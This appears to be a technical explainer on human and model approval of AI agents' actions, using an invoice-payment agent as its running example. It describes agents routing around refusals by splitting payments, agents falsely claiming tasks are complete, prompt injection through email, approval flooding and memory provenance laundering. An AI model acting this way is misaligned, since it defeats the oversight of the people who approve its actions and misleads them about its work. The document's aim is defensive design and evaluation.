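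Limits set in advance help only if they settle whether an action may go ahead, as Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another group wrote four standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The first group blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, and the group with rules blocked 39.6%.

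Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 199 excess actions they were asked about. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time when Yan included the time spent writing them.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. One excess action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and everyone in the rules group who was asked approved it. Yan also assigned all the late recruits to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully randomised. Even so, it seems better for the finance department to write firm limits once than for each clerk to choose "ask" every time.

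### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Separation of duties means that nobody controls every step of a sensitive action. In particular, the person who requests it may not approve it. Long before computers, accounts offices had one employee order the goods, another confirm that they had arrived and a third sign the cheque. A thief therefore needed an accomplice, and other people had a chance to catch a mistake. Banks apply the same principle in their software, where one employee enters a transfer and another releases it.

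Two-person approval requires two approvers besides the requester, or in some versions one approver plus the requester. In finance, for example, a cheque may need two signatures. Software teams use similar rules for releases. When a developer proposes a change, the code repository blocks it until another developer has reviewed it. For sensitive code, a team may require two reviewers.

A second approver adds limited protection if neither approver reads the request. If each catches 13.6% of bad requests, as the testers did, and their mistakes are independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. In practice their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because each might assume that the other had checked. The gateway can help by hiding the first decision until the second person has decided. The company can also give them different jobs, so that one checks the account and the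 other checks that the company owes the money.

### When the requester or the approver is an agent

The invoice agent acts for the clerk, so the gateway should treat the clerk as the requester. The clerk can usefully confirm that the agent did what they asked, but this doesn't count as independent approval. If it did, a dishonest clerk could have the agent submit a false invoice and then approve it.

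The agent itself must have no means of approving. YoloFS enforces this for files, since an agent can prepare changes but cannot commit them.

Agents also react to a refusal differently from most employees. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that they are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. If an approver refuses a $24,000 invoice, the agent might submit three $8,000 payments, each below the limit for two-person approval. The gateway should therefore add up recent payments to the same supplier and apply a refusal to every payment toward that invoice. The approver also needs to see the earlier payments. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

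If the approver is also an agent, giving the two agents separate accounts does not make them independent. Agents that run on the same model and read the same email are likely to make the same mistake. One employee might also control both agents and so be approving their own request. The gateway therefore needs a record of who is responsible for each agent, and has to check whether they are the same person. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade outlet, reports that the six-agency guidance describes compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments while the audit logs look legitimate.

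When one agent gives work to another, the task can also appear to have user approval that it never received. In Claude Code, the main agent's instruction reaches the helper agent as if it were a message from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it is still possible to see that the agent chose it. It checks again before the helper returns its results, in case something the helper read has taken control of it.

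### The invoice rules and their weekly workload

The $48,200 invoice with account 4417 needs both a confirmed account and two approvals. The company could handle it in four steps:

1. The clerk calls the supplier on the phone number already in the supplier record. Whoever wrote the email may also have chosen any number it gives. If somebody changed the number on file in the past month, the clerk uses an older contact, because a patient fraudster would change the phone number first.
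2. If the supplier confirms 4417, a colleague who did not make the call enters it in the supplier record and notes who confirmed it and when.
3. The agent submits the payment again, and the gateway now finds that the account comes from the supplier record.
4. Two managers who did neither of the earlier jobs approve the payment.

This takes four people. A smaller company could let one of the approvers update the record, since the other approver would still be independent of the change. If the supplier says it never changed banks, the company refuses the payment and treats the email as attempted fraud.

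To estimate the workload, suppose the company receives 400 invoices a week. Of these, 280 are for $2,000 or less, 90 are for between $2,000 and $10,000, and 30 are for more than $10,000. Twenty of the 280 have no matching purchase order and need one approver. Twelve of the 400 list a new bank account. An approval takes three minutes and a call to a supplier takes 15.

| Weekly work | Two people above $10,000 | Two people above $2,000 |
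|---|---|---|
| Payments that need two people | 30 | 120 |
| Approvals for those payments | 60 | 240 |
| Single approvals for missing purchase orders | 20 | 20 |
| Calls about new accounts | 12 | 12 |
| Total reviews | 92 | 272 |
| Staff time | 7 hours | 16 hours |

With the lower threshold, each of the two managers would see 24 payments a day instead of six. The extra 180 reviews would add fairly little protection, because the gateway already checks where the money is going and whether the amount matches a purchase order. They might catch a false invoice matched to a real order, but they would leave the managers less time for the 30 largest payments. It seems better to keep the $10,000 threshold and have someone check a random sample of 20 smaller payments each week, which would add about an hour of work.

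Asking the clerk to approve every tool call would be far worse. At three calls per invoice, the clerk would see 1,200 prompts a week, or 240 a day.

### A model as approver

A company could instead have a model review the requests, which would allow every action to be checked at little cost. In Anthropic's experiment, the model approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, and its performance did not decline during a session. Many users have already turned off their approval prompts, so without a model, nothing would review their agents' actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made the model approver the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

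Wang, Li and Tian argue that a model should help people decide but should not make the final decision. A request such as "fix this bug" is often too vague to show whether the user would accept a particular action. Sometimes the request leaves out necessary facts, which even a better model couldn't supply. An attacker may also steer the reviewing model. They add that none of the 21 systems they surveyed relied on a model alone. Anthropic's new default has weakened that last argument because it lets the model approve actions without asking a person.

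The point about missing facts seems strongest for payments. A human approver may not know whether the supplier has changed banks either, but can call to find out. A model can do something similar by passing the question to a person, but that brings back the problem of careless approval. Yan tested this arrangement with a third group. The model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

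Restricting what an approver sees makes it harder to manipulate. Anthropic's approver sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. A hostile email therefore cannot address it directly, and the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. AWS, by contrast, recommends showing human reviewers the agent's reasoning. If a company does this, the screen should label the reasoning as the agent's own account.

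An approver who cannot see the tool results cannot tell whether the agent found an account number in a trusted record, copied it from an email or made it up. The gateway could supply this information from the provenance record without passing on any of the email's wording, for example by showing "account found in external email; differs from supplier record". This would give the approver the most important fact while leaving an attacker little text to exploit.

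Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its tests on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the approver missed 17%. For the invoice agent, a model could check the roughly 350 small payments that need no human approval and hold any that seem odd. It should not be able to release a payment that the rules have held, or count as one of the two people who must approve a large payment. If the model missed a bad invoice, the company would be no worse off than without it, and a false alarm would lead to one extra review.

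## Tying an approval to one exact action

When two managers approve a payment of $48,200, the gateway has to recognise that payment and refuse any other the agent presents under the same approval. European banks do something similar for online payments under a rule called dynamic linking.

Article 5 of the EU's payment regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires a bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for the original amount and payee. If either changes, the code becomes invalid, as Gervais explains in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*. A code for a $50 payment to a bookshop therefore can't be used to send $5,000 to somebody else.

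The code for a batch of payments must be specific to the total and the payees, according to a Q&A published by the EBA, the EU's banking authority. Read literally, this would still allow two amounts in a batch to be swapped, because the total and the payees would stay the same. An approval for the invoice agent's Thursday batch should cover the payee, account and amount on every line.

### What an agent's approval needs

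Two fields are too few to tie an agent's approval to one action, because an approval that named only the supplier and $48,200 would fit a payment to 4417 as well as one to 0962. Other fields matter for other tools, such as the recipients of an email or the path of a file.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) extend dynamic linking to any tool call. They define seven properties an approval needs and test them with Agent Step-Up, a gateway they built. The invoice examples here are invented.

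| Property | Requirement | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The agent cannot read, forge or answer the approval | Managers approve on their phones, not in the agent's chat |
| Effect binding | The approval covers every argument, and nothing else runs under it | It covers the full account number, amount, currency, payee and invoice number |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works once | It allows one payment within an hour |
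| Trusted display | Trusted software generates what the approver reads from the action itself | The gateway fills in the screen and marks any comment by the agent as untrusted |
| Verifiability | A third party can check the approval | An auditor can confirm that a manager's device signed it |
| Scope | A permission for similar actions stays within signed limits | It may leave the amount open up to a cap, but never the account |
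| Flood resistance | The agent cannot win approval by sending more requests | The gateway limits open requests and locks the agent out after repeated refusals |

Whether an approval is independent of the agent depends on where the approval takes place. A passkey, a signing key held on a device, counts as a separate factor when a person logs in with it, but it provides no independence from the agent if it is stored on the computer that runs the agent.

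One of these properties can also hold while another fails. A manager's signature can cover the right payment while the screen shows a different one, or the screen can be accurate while the approval remains valid for a second payment.

### From a tool call to a signed approval

Agent Step-Up handles a call that needs approval in six steps:

1. The gateway rewrites the call as a standard description. Software can write the same amount as `48200` or `48200.00` and put the fields in any order, so the gateway first converts everything to one form. Each tool has a fixed list of arguments with set types, and the gateway refuses a call with an argument that isn't on the list.
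2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the description.
3. It stores the description and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending approval.
4. It generates a card from the description and sends it to the approver's phone without passing it through the agent.
5. If the person approves, the phone signs a challenge that contains the hash.
6. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. The gateway checks that the approval is valid, marks it as used and runs the stored description.

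Marking the approval as used happens in a single indivisible operation, so two requests that arrive together cannot both trigger a payment. The calculation looks like this:

```
h = SHA-256(JCS(description))
c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))
```

JCS is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers. The nonce is a random value that the gateway uses only once. If the person has also agreed to similar actions in future, the `grant_digest` field holds the hash of the limits; otherwise it is empty. The phone uses its private key to sign a message containing `c`, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

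The phone signs `c` without displaying it. The approver sees whatever the web page shows, so the page has to come from the gateway. Printing the hash on the card and asking people to compare it would not help much. Gervais notes that NIST's login guidelines no longer accept prompts that ask users to compare two codes and approve, because many users approve without comparing.

He also distinguishes between several things that a product might report as "human approved". WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, can record that somebody touched the device, or that the device checked a PIN or fingerprint. Neither record shows what the person understood. Either record is evidence of a decision about a particular payment only if the page showed the payment accurately and the signature covers the same details.

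The approval process takes little computing time. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the signature, excluding network delays and the time a person takes to decide.

### The invoice at $48,200

Suppose the supplier has confirmed by phone that it now banks at 4417, and a colleague has updated supplier record 311. The agent requests the payment again, and the gateway writes this description:

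```
{
  "account":        "<full number ending 4417>",
  "account_source": "supplier record 311, version 8",
  "agent":          "invoice agent, configuration 14",
  "amount":         "48200.00",
  "amount_source":  "email m-5521",
  "currency":       "USD",
  "expires":        "2026-10-06T16:00:00Z",
  "invoice":        "INV-7730",
  "issued":         "2026-10-06T15:00:00Z",
  "payee":          "supplier 311",
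  "requester":      "u-117",
  "tool":           "send_payment"
}
```

The two source fields come from the provenance record. Agent Step-Up's cards show only an origin that the agent itself reports, marked as unverified. Because the description includes the sources, the managers' signatures cover them, and an auditor can later confirm what the managers knew about the account.

The card's title would be "Pay $48,200.00 to" followed by the supplier's name and the full account number. Two accounts can share their last four digits, so a card that showed only "ending 4417" could look identical for two different payments. Below the title, the card would warn that this is the first payment to the account and list the remaining fields. The agent's explanation would be in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

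Tsipursky adds in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that the approver should have a visible way to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. This would help a manager who recognises the supplier but not the invoice.

Kodathala and colleagues model one approver for each action. If two managers had to approve, the gateway would need valid signatures over the same `h` from two different people before paying. The one-hour limit has to leave time for both to sign. Tsipursky suggests five minutes for a narrowly defined action, but an approval that short could expire while the second manager is in a meeting. A longer limit gives circumstances more time to change after approval, which is a particular problem for long workflows.

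### The invoice at $52,800

Before the agent sends the payment, the supplier emails a revised invoice for $52,800. The payee and account are the same, and the difference is only $4,600. The new description has a different hash:

```
h1 = SHA-256(JCS({..., "amount": "48200.00", ...}))
h2 = SHA-256(JCS({..., "amount": "52800.00", ...}))
h1 ≠ h2
```

Both managers signed a challenge containing `h1`. If the agent requests $52,800 under that approval, the gateway computes `h2`, finds that the hashes differ and refuses. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway pays the stored $48,200. To pay $52,800, the gateway has to store a new description, generate a new card and collect two new signatures.

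The managers might well have approved the higher figure, but nobody asked them. They might also have wanted to know why the price rose after their approval. The agent also shouldn't send the extra $4,600 as a separate small payment. A gateway that adds up the payments toward each invoice would refer that request to the managers too.

Tsipursky says a material change should invalidate an approval. A hash changes with any edit, material or not, so even a one-cent correction would need a new approval. If small corrections are common, the managers could sign a limit in advance, such as "up to $50,000 to this account for invoice INV-7730". That would cover a one-cent correction but not a payment of $52,800. In Agent Step-Up, these wider permissions also have an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. The gateway builds them from an approved action instead of accepting the agent's wording.

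### How existing agent frameworks handle approval

Developers usually build agents with a framework, and most frameworks have some way to pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of these frameworks. They ran nine with a stand-in for the language model, so that the results would not depend on a model's behavior, and inspected the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval feature.

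Eight approval features allowed a test of effect binding. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed.

| Approval feature | Effect binding | Single use | Limit on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Partly | No |
| AutoGen, code approval | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| MCP Python SDK | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Google ADK | Partly | Partly | No |
| LangGraph | No | Partly | No |
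| Agno | No | Partly | No |
| Pydantic AI | No | Partly | No |
| CrewAI, tool-call hook | No, low severity | Yes | Not tested |

Where approvals were only partly single-use, they had no nonce or expiry of their own. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven features for flooding, and none limited the number of requests within a run. In five, one turn by the model could open 20 approval requests. They also concluded, from reading the documentation and code, that no runtime produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify.

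An earlier paper reported missing effect binding in Agno up to version 3.0.9. The audit found the same weakness in 3.1.3, the latest release tested, so a company should test the version it runs rather than rely on a published list of affected versions.

The audit covers what each framework provides by default. A developer can add a trusted screen, give each approval a nonce and let only a trusted service resume a paused agent. The table omits the independence requirement because every approval function that runs inside the agent's own process fails it under the study's assumptions. Kodathala and colleagues did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

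### What the formal proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues modelled their design in Tamarin, a program that tries to prove statements about a security protocol and looks for counterexamples. The model treats the agent as an attacker that chooses every tool call, sees everything the gateway returns and can open any number of sessions. Tamarin proved that each approval allows at most one execution and, under three assumptions, that the gateway executes only what the person approved:

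- The person decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the holder of the device can register a person's first key.
- The page shows the card that matches the challenge it asks the phone to sign.

When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. All 53 statements they checked came out as expected. Some of these statements concerned weaker designs or versions without an assumption and were expected to fail, so the 53 results are not all proofs of good properties of Agent Step-Up.

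The assumptions limit what a signature can prove in a dispute. If registration was secure, an auditor with the manager's public key can verify that the manager's device signed the hash for $48,200. To conclude that the manager agreed to the payment, the auditor also has to trust the page and assume the manager read it.

The proof covers a mathematical model of the protocol, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, which could contain mistakes. The model omits expiry times and any text that a wider permission leaves open. It also assumes that different actions always produce different cards, which Kodathala and colleagues tested in the software but did not prove.

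### Tests with simulated approvers

Every approver in the study was either a language model or a short program that imitated a person, with error rates chosen by Kodathala and colleagues. One such program compared every field on the card with the task and made no mistakes. Another missed a changed name in an email address 20% of the time, and another accepted whatever the agent wrote. Because no people took part, the results can be used to identify which parts of the design matter, but not to estimate how many bad payments a finance manager would catch.

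Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials and replayed 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. Some trials tested whether an approval still held after the approver had given it. With the simulated approver that missed some differences, attacks that relied on missing effect binding, single use or scope succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session instead of an exact action. None succeeded against Agent Step-Up. The results for effect binding and single use depend least on the approver, because the gateway checks both after the approver has decided. The result for scope depends more on the approver, because a careless one may agree to a wider permission without reading it.

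Display and flooding also depend heavily on the approver. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Comparison | Simulated approver | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's false description → trusted card | Compares every field | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Agent's false description → trusted card with the agent's text | Believes the agent | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Agent's false description → trusted card without the agent's text | Believes the agent | 0.54 | 0.05 |
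| Card with payee and amount only → full card | Misses some differences | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| No flood limits → flood limits | Misses some differences | 1.00 | 0.45–0.60 |

The remaining 0.03 are actions the policy allowed without asking anyone. The fourth row supports covering and showing more than the two fields in the European rule, although it compares only what the designs displayed, because both bound the approval to the whole call.

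To limit floods of requests, the gateway allowed one open request per session and six calls a minute, merged identical requests, and locked the agent out after three refusals. Even under these strict limits, roughly half the floods ended with an approval, because each request that got through gave the approver another chance to make a mistake. The exact rate depends on the error rates Kodathala and colleagues assumed. It seems safer to suspend the invoice agent after one refusal of a large payment and have a person find out why it made the request.

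Wider permissions had mixed effects. In the test of scope, offering an "allow similar" option reduced the rate of successful attacks from 0.20 to zero for the approver that missed some differences. For a careless approver that accepted 30% of requests unread, the option raised the rate from 0.30 to 0.70, because accepting one request also approved later actions. A company could reserve such permissions for people who set payment policy.

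Agent Step-Up completed all of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with the simulated approvers, at an average of 0.75 approval requests per task.

### Language models reading the card

In a separate test, 15 language models from nine vendors acted as approvers. Each judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious. Each time, the models saw the user's task and either the agent's description or the trusted card, with or without the agent's explanation.

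The models caught 30% of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted card. Every model improved, with individual rates ranging from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the card. In one example, the description left out part of the action, and all 15 models approved the action when shown the description but refused it when shown the card.

The size of the improvement is partly due to how the test worked. Some descriptions contained no sign of the attack, and one was identical to the description of a harmless request, so no approver could have caught those attacks from the descriptions alone. The test shows that a model can use the facts when the gateway supplies them, not that it has good judgment in general. The card was least effective when a wrong value looked plausible. In those cases, the models caught 88% of the attacks. A changed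 account number could easily be one of these cases.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, compared with none when shown the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real messages, Kodathala and colleagues put placeholder text in the emails, and 88 of the 103 refusals cited that text. Without those 88, the rate would be about 2%. That is probably closer to what a company would see, but it comes from only 11 requests.

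Removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of these models, whereas the simulated approver that took the agent at its word relied on the explanation completely. The study doesn't show whether a tired manager would behave more like the models or the simulated approver, so collapsing the explanation seems a sensible precaution.

### Whether a second device helps

Kodathala and colleagues compared Agent Step-Up with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. The results matched in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The three differences came from the "allow similar" option, which only Agent Step-Up offered.

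They report no measurable gain from the second device. But none of their tests gave the attacker control of the computer's screen, so the tests could not have shown the main benefit of a phone. A phone also lets a manager approve with a key that is never on the agent's computer, and it produces the signature that an outside auditor can check.

TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* goes further and argues for using a separate hardware key for high-risk actions. It is an opinion piece by a product manager at Yubico, which sells such keys. The argument that the key is harder to steal is reasonable, but a hardware key doesn't prevent the approval card from being inaccurate.

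For the invoice company, a phone or hardware key seems worth the effort for payments above $10,000, where an auditor may want to see the signatures. A trusted screen on a separate, locked-down computer could be enough for smaller decisions.

### What the agent protocols cover

Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that the cryptography in Agent Step-Up is not new. Other projects had already tied approvals to hashes of exact actions, and the researchers tested two of them.

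Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is for purchases made by agents. The user signs a "mandate" that either covers a particular purchase or sets limits for purchases made while the user is away. AP2's reference software passed every test of effect binding that Kodathala and colleagues ran. Its sample card doesn't guarantee that two different payees will look different, which is a gap in trusted display that the developer has to fix. The developer must also store a running total if a spending limit is to apply across several payments.

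Google has also worked with Mastercard on Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, describes it as a signed record of the consumer's identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. Such a record would help settle a dispute over whether a purchase stayed within the instructions.

Microsoft's design, ADR 0030, is part of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. It hashes the whole action, accepts each approval only once and blocks the action if any check fails. It does not count a language model's output as human approval. Kodathala and colleagues call it the strongest outside design they tested. However, it does not require the approver's own signature, and it leaves the card and the limits on requests to the developer. The software wrote some decimal numbers in a non-standard way, so a checker in another programming language could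 compute a different hash. That mismatch would block a legitimate payment but would not let a false one through.

The elicitation feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool server ask the user a question. In form mode, the server writes the question, the protocol's software development kit passes the text along unchanged, and the user's software shows it. The answer isn't tied to a particular action. The kit passed the audit's binding test because the tool server kept the arguments itself, but the user's "accept" did not name them. The specification directs sensitive requests to a separate web page and recommends that the user's software limit how often servers can ask.

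| | AP2 | Microsoft's design | MCP form | Agent Step-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval covers the exact action | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approver signs the action | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Card generated from the action | Sample provided | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Yes |
| Limits on requests | Not applicable | Left to the developer | Recommended | Yes |

Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, lets an agent pause a task to ask for input or further authentication. The developer still has to decide what an approval contains, who displays it and how the receiving agent checks it. If the invoice agent passed the payment to a treasury agent, the treasury agent's gateway would need the description and the managers' signatures, not just an "approved" message, and would have to compute the hash itself.

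Several people have submitted drafts proposing a common format for such evidence to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. These are individual proposals that have not been adopted as standards. Schrock (2026), in *Human-Authorization Binding*, counts eleven other drafts that leave a place for human approval without defining what goes there. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) describes a receipt for one exact action that outsiders can check without relying on the company's own systems. In *OASNT* (2026), a key in the approver's device signs a hash of the action together with a hash of the text shown to the approver. The second hash would help an auditor establish what the managers had read if the company later redesigned its card.

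### The Human Approval and Presence Specification

In September 2026, iProov, a company that sells face verification, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS). Under HAPS, software pauses an action, shows it to a person, obtains proof that the person is present and approves, and checks that proof before the action runs. The company using HAPS decides which actions need approval and what proof to accept, such as a passkey or a face check. iProov describes the specification as experimental and has released a partial reference implementation and test data.

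In October, iProov launched the first service based on HAPS. When a company's policy requires approval, the service shows the action to a named person and checks their face. It then issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action. According to iProov, changing the amount or destination invalidates the credential, so the $52,800 invoice would need a new approval here too.

The face check adds evidence about who took part, which a shared phone or borrowed PIN might not give. Gervais distinguishes three claims: that a face matches a stored one, that a living person was present, and that this person agreed to a specific action. A face scan can support the first two. Establishing the third depends on an accurate display and on software that compares the approved action with the one about to run.

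Other companies sell approval services. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a gateway from Hypr that asks a supervisor to approve sensitive actions with a passkey, and a protocol from Proof, called x401, that produces signed evidence of the terms a person approved. In Proof's protocol, the agent presents the action to the user. A company considering it should ask which software writes the text on the screen, because a signature doesn't make up for the lack of a trusted display.

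Gervais also recommends recording whether a person confirmed an action at the time or it ran under an earlier policy. The invoice agent pays most bills under $10,000 without asking anyone, because they match a purchase order and the supplier record. The records of these payments should name the policy and whoever approved it. They should not be labeled "human-approved", as the $52,800 payment would be once both managers had signed.

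## Keeping records and approvals valid in long workflows

The managers' approval covers one payment and lasts an hour, but the work behind the payment can take weeks. Agents may order the goods, confirm that they arrived and match the invoice to the order in separate sessions. A gateway that checks one call at a time doesn't determine whether the decision to pay rested on a policy still in force, whether the earlier tasks were actually finished, or what the company must redo when a policy or fact changes.

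*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes MATRIX, a prototype that makes these three checks. It keeps the state of the work outside the model, in an append-only log with six kinds of record. The invoice examples are invented.

| Record | Contents | For the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Policies and delegations, each with a version and status | Payment rules, version 7, in force |
| Facts | Accepted facts with their sources, including known gaps | Supplier 311 banks at 0962 |
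| Decisions | Rulings, with the policies and facts they relied on | Pay invoice INV-7730 |
| Tasks | Work to do, with preconditions and a definition of done | Confirm delivery; done when the warehouse has signed a delivery note |
| Receipts | Each attempt at a task and its evidence | The signed note |
| Verdicts | Whether the work is complete, needs redoing or goes to a person | Complete |

Links show which versions each decision, task, receipt and verdict depended on. Models still read the documents and judge which policies apply, while ordinary software checks the references, evidence and links. MATRIX will therefore record the wrong policy if a model picks it.

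### Whether the decision rested on a policy in force

Let G be the set of records that are in force, authoritative and applicable to a decision, and let C be the set that the agent cites as governing it. Salas defines two conditions:

```
sound:     C ⊆ G     every cited record governs the decision
complete:  G ⊆ C     every governing record is cited
```

Completeness applies when justifying the decision requires every record in G. Suppose the payment rules and the approval limits both govern a payment, and the company's files also contain an expired waiver.

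| Records the agent cites | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rules, approval limits | Yes | Yes |
| Payment rules | Yes | No |
| Payment rules, approval limits, expired waiver | No | Yes |

The agent could make the same correct payment in all three cases. But in the bottom row, it might rely on the waiver again next month, when the waiver would make a difference.

Salas wrote five scenarios and 13 company records to test this, and ran each scenario three times with Phi-4, a small model. The ordinary agent searched the records, chose an action and cited the authority for it. In the MATRIX version, a separate model call judged which records applied. Both versions chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six runs the ordinary agent cited records that did not govern the decision.

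All six errors came from two scenarios that had no governing record, so the correct response was to cite nothing. MATRIX made no such errors when it looked for governing records only in cases the model had flagged as consequential, and two when it looked in every case. MATRIX also used 20% to 37% more model calls. The ordinary agent had no separate step for checking citations, so that step may explain the improvement better than the log does.

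*Same Action, Different Justification* tests models that review agents' actions. Its benchmark pairs runs that end in the same tool call, but only one run in each pair reached it by an authorised route. Three models given only the tool, target and arguments scored near zero in cases where the answer depended on the limits of a delegated permission or on whether the chain of permissions could be verified.

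### Evidence that a task is finished

MATRIX treats an agent's statement that it has finished a task as a claim to be checked. Software compares the evidence on the receipt with the task's definition of done, and the task stays open if they don't match. A failed receipt stays in the log even after a later attempt succeeds.

Salas compared this with an agent that reviewed its own plan before starting. He ran a six-task approval of a new vendor three times. The agent's reviewed plan was correct every time, but in all three runs it declared the whole job complete even though one task lacked its required evidence. MATRIX kept that task open. In a follow-up, it reported to the agent what was missing and closed the job once a valid receipt arrived.

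Because Salas planted the missing evidence and built MATRIX to look for it, this result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often agents make false claims. In a later test, an experimental version of MATRIX accepted two of three deliberately deceptive runs because a revised response from the model skipped the final check. MATRIX now recalculates the verdict from the receipts each time.

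For the invoice, the gateway should look for the delivery note in the warehouse's own system, which the agent cannot write to. It should not accept "goods received" in the agent's message as evidence of delivery.

### What to redo after a change

When a new version of a policy or fact replaces an old one, MATRIX follows the dependency links from the old version. It marks every decision, task, receipt and verdict they reach as out of date, issues replacement tasks and leaves the rest unchanged.

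Suppose the company lowers its threshold for two-person approval from $10,000 to $5,000. An unpaid $7,000 invoice with one approval now needs a second, but the warehouse doesn't have to confirm the delivery again. If the supplier's account changes instead, approvals that relied on the old account are out of date for every unpaid invoice, whatever the amount.

In Salas's test, a new privacy policy changed the evidence needed for one of the six vendor tasks. MATRIX repeated only that task and kept the other five receipts, while an agent without dependency links repeated all six. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated three tasks and the other agent repeated 18. Both left the work up to date, so the links saved effort without making the result more correct. Both agents were told about the new policy, so the test didn't measure whether either would notice a change. A missing link would be worse than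 having no links, because the company would trust a result it should have redone.

Keeping this state outside the model can also protect it from compaction. Salas gave a model a long history containing two corrections, shortened to fit its context. Using summaries produced in three different ways, the model fully recovered the later correction in 1, 7 and 0 of 40 runs. With a query to the stored records, it recovered the correction in all 40 runs in each case. In a later test, the summary kept what the model needed, so the benefit of external storage depends on what the summary drops.

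### A completeness rule that blocked every complete packet

MATRIX can also withhold a decision when a required kind of document is missing. In all 12 runs with a missing policy source, MATRIX suggested passing the case to a person, which Phi-4 never did. In 120 runs with complete documents, MATRIX raised no false alarms. But Salas wrote both the rule and the cases, and he added the complete cases after seeing the first result.

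He then tried a completeness rule on 30 synthetic packets of documents that had been prepared without reference to the rule. Separate model sessions, with no human experts, wrote the packets and judged which were complete. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete packets and all seven complete ones, so its 77% accuracy was simply the share of packets that were incomplete.

Salas tried to fix the rule by making it recognise different wordings. The revised rule still blocked 17 of 20 complete packets in a larger set, which was no longer a fresh test.

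The software had enforced the rule perfectly, but the rule required the wrong thing, and correct enforcement can't reveal that. Suppose the company is thinking of goods such as printer paper and office chairs when it requires a signed delivery note for every invoice. Following that rule correctly, the gateway will block every bill from the company's lawyers, who deliver nothing to the warehouse. If the person who wrote the rule also writes the test cases, they will probably all be invoices for goods, and the rule will pass. A better test would use old invoices that someone else had chosen and finance staff had already judged.

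### How stored data loses its origin

The account rule is reliable only if the supplier record is trustworthy. Suppose that in September, when agents could still edit supplier records, an agent tidying them up copied account 4417 from an email into record 311. In October, the invoice agent looks up the supplier and finds 4417. The provenance record correctly gives the source as supplier record 311, the payment passes the account rule, and the managers see a trusted source. The warning that this is the first payment to the account may be the only remaining clue that something is wrong.

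An agent's memory can lose the record of its origin in the same way, as with the saved note about 4417. In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an agent summarises a web page's instruction as "user workflow memory", and a later session treats the instruction as the user's habit. The summary may contain no suspicious wording for a filter to catch.

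Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that signing each memory entry doesn't solve this. The agent did write the summary, so its signature is valid. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that current defences usually check an entry only when the agent writes it.

### Carrying the origin with the data

Xu and colleagues propose a rule, similar to the one for combining labels, that gives a claim in a summary no more authority than its least trusted source.

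The scale runs from unknown, through external content, trusted tools and the user's history, to facts the user has confirmed and system data. The software around the agent assigns the level, so writing "confirmed by user" in a memory has no effect. Only a recorded confirmation for the same user, target and kind of action can raise the level. Purchases and other consequential actions need a confirmed source.

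Without a defence, attacks through memories summarised by the model Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 93% of the synthetic cases. The rule blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests where the origin data was intact. All the legitimate high-risk actions came with a recorded confirmation, so the tests don't measure how often real users would have to supply one.

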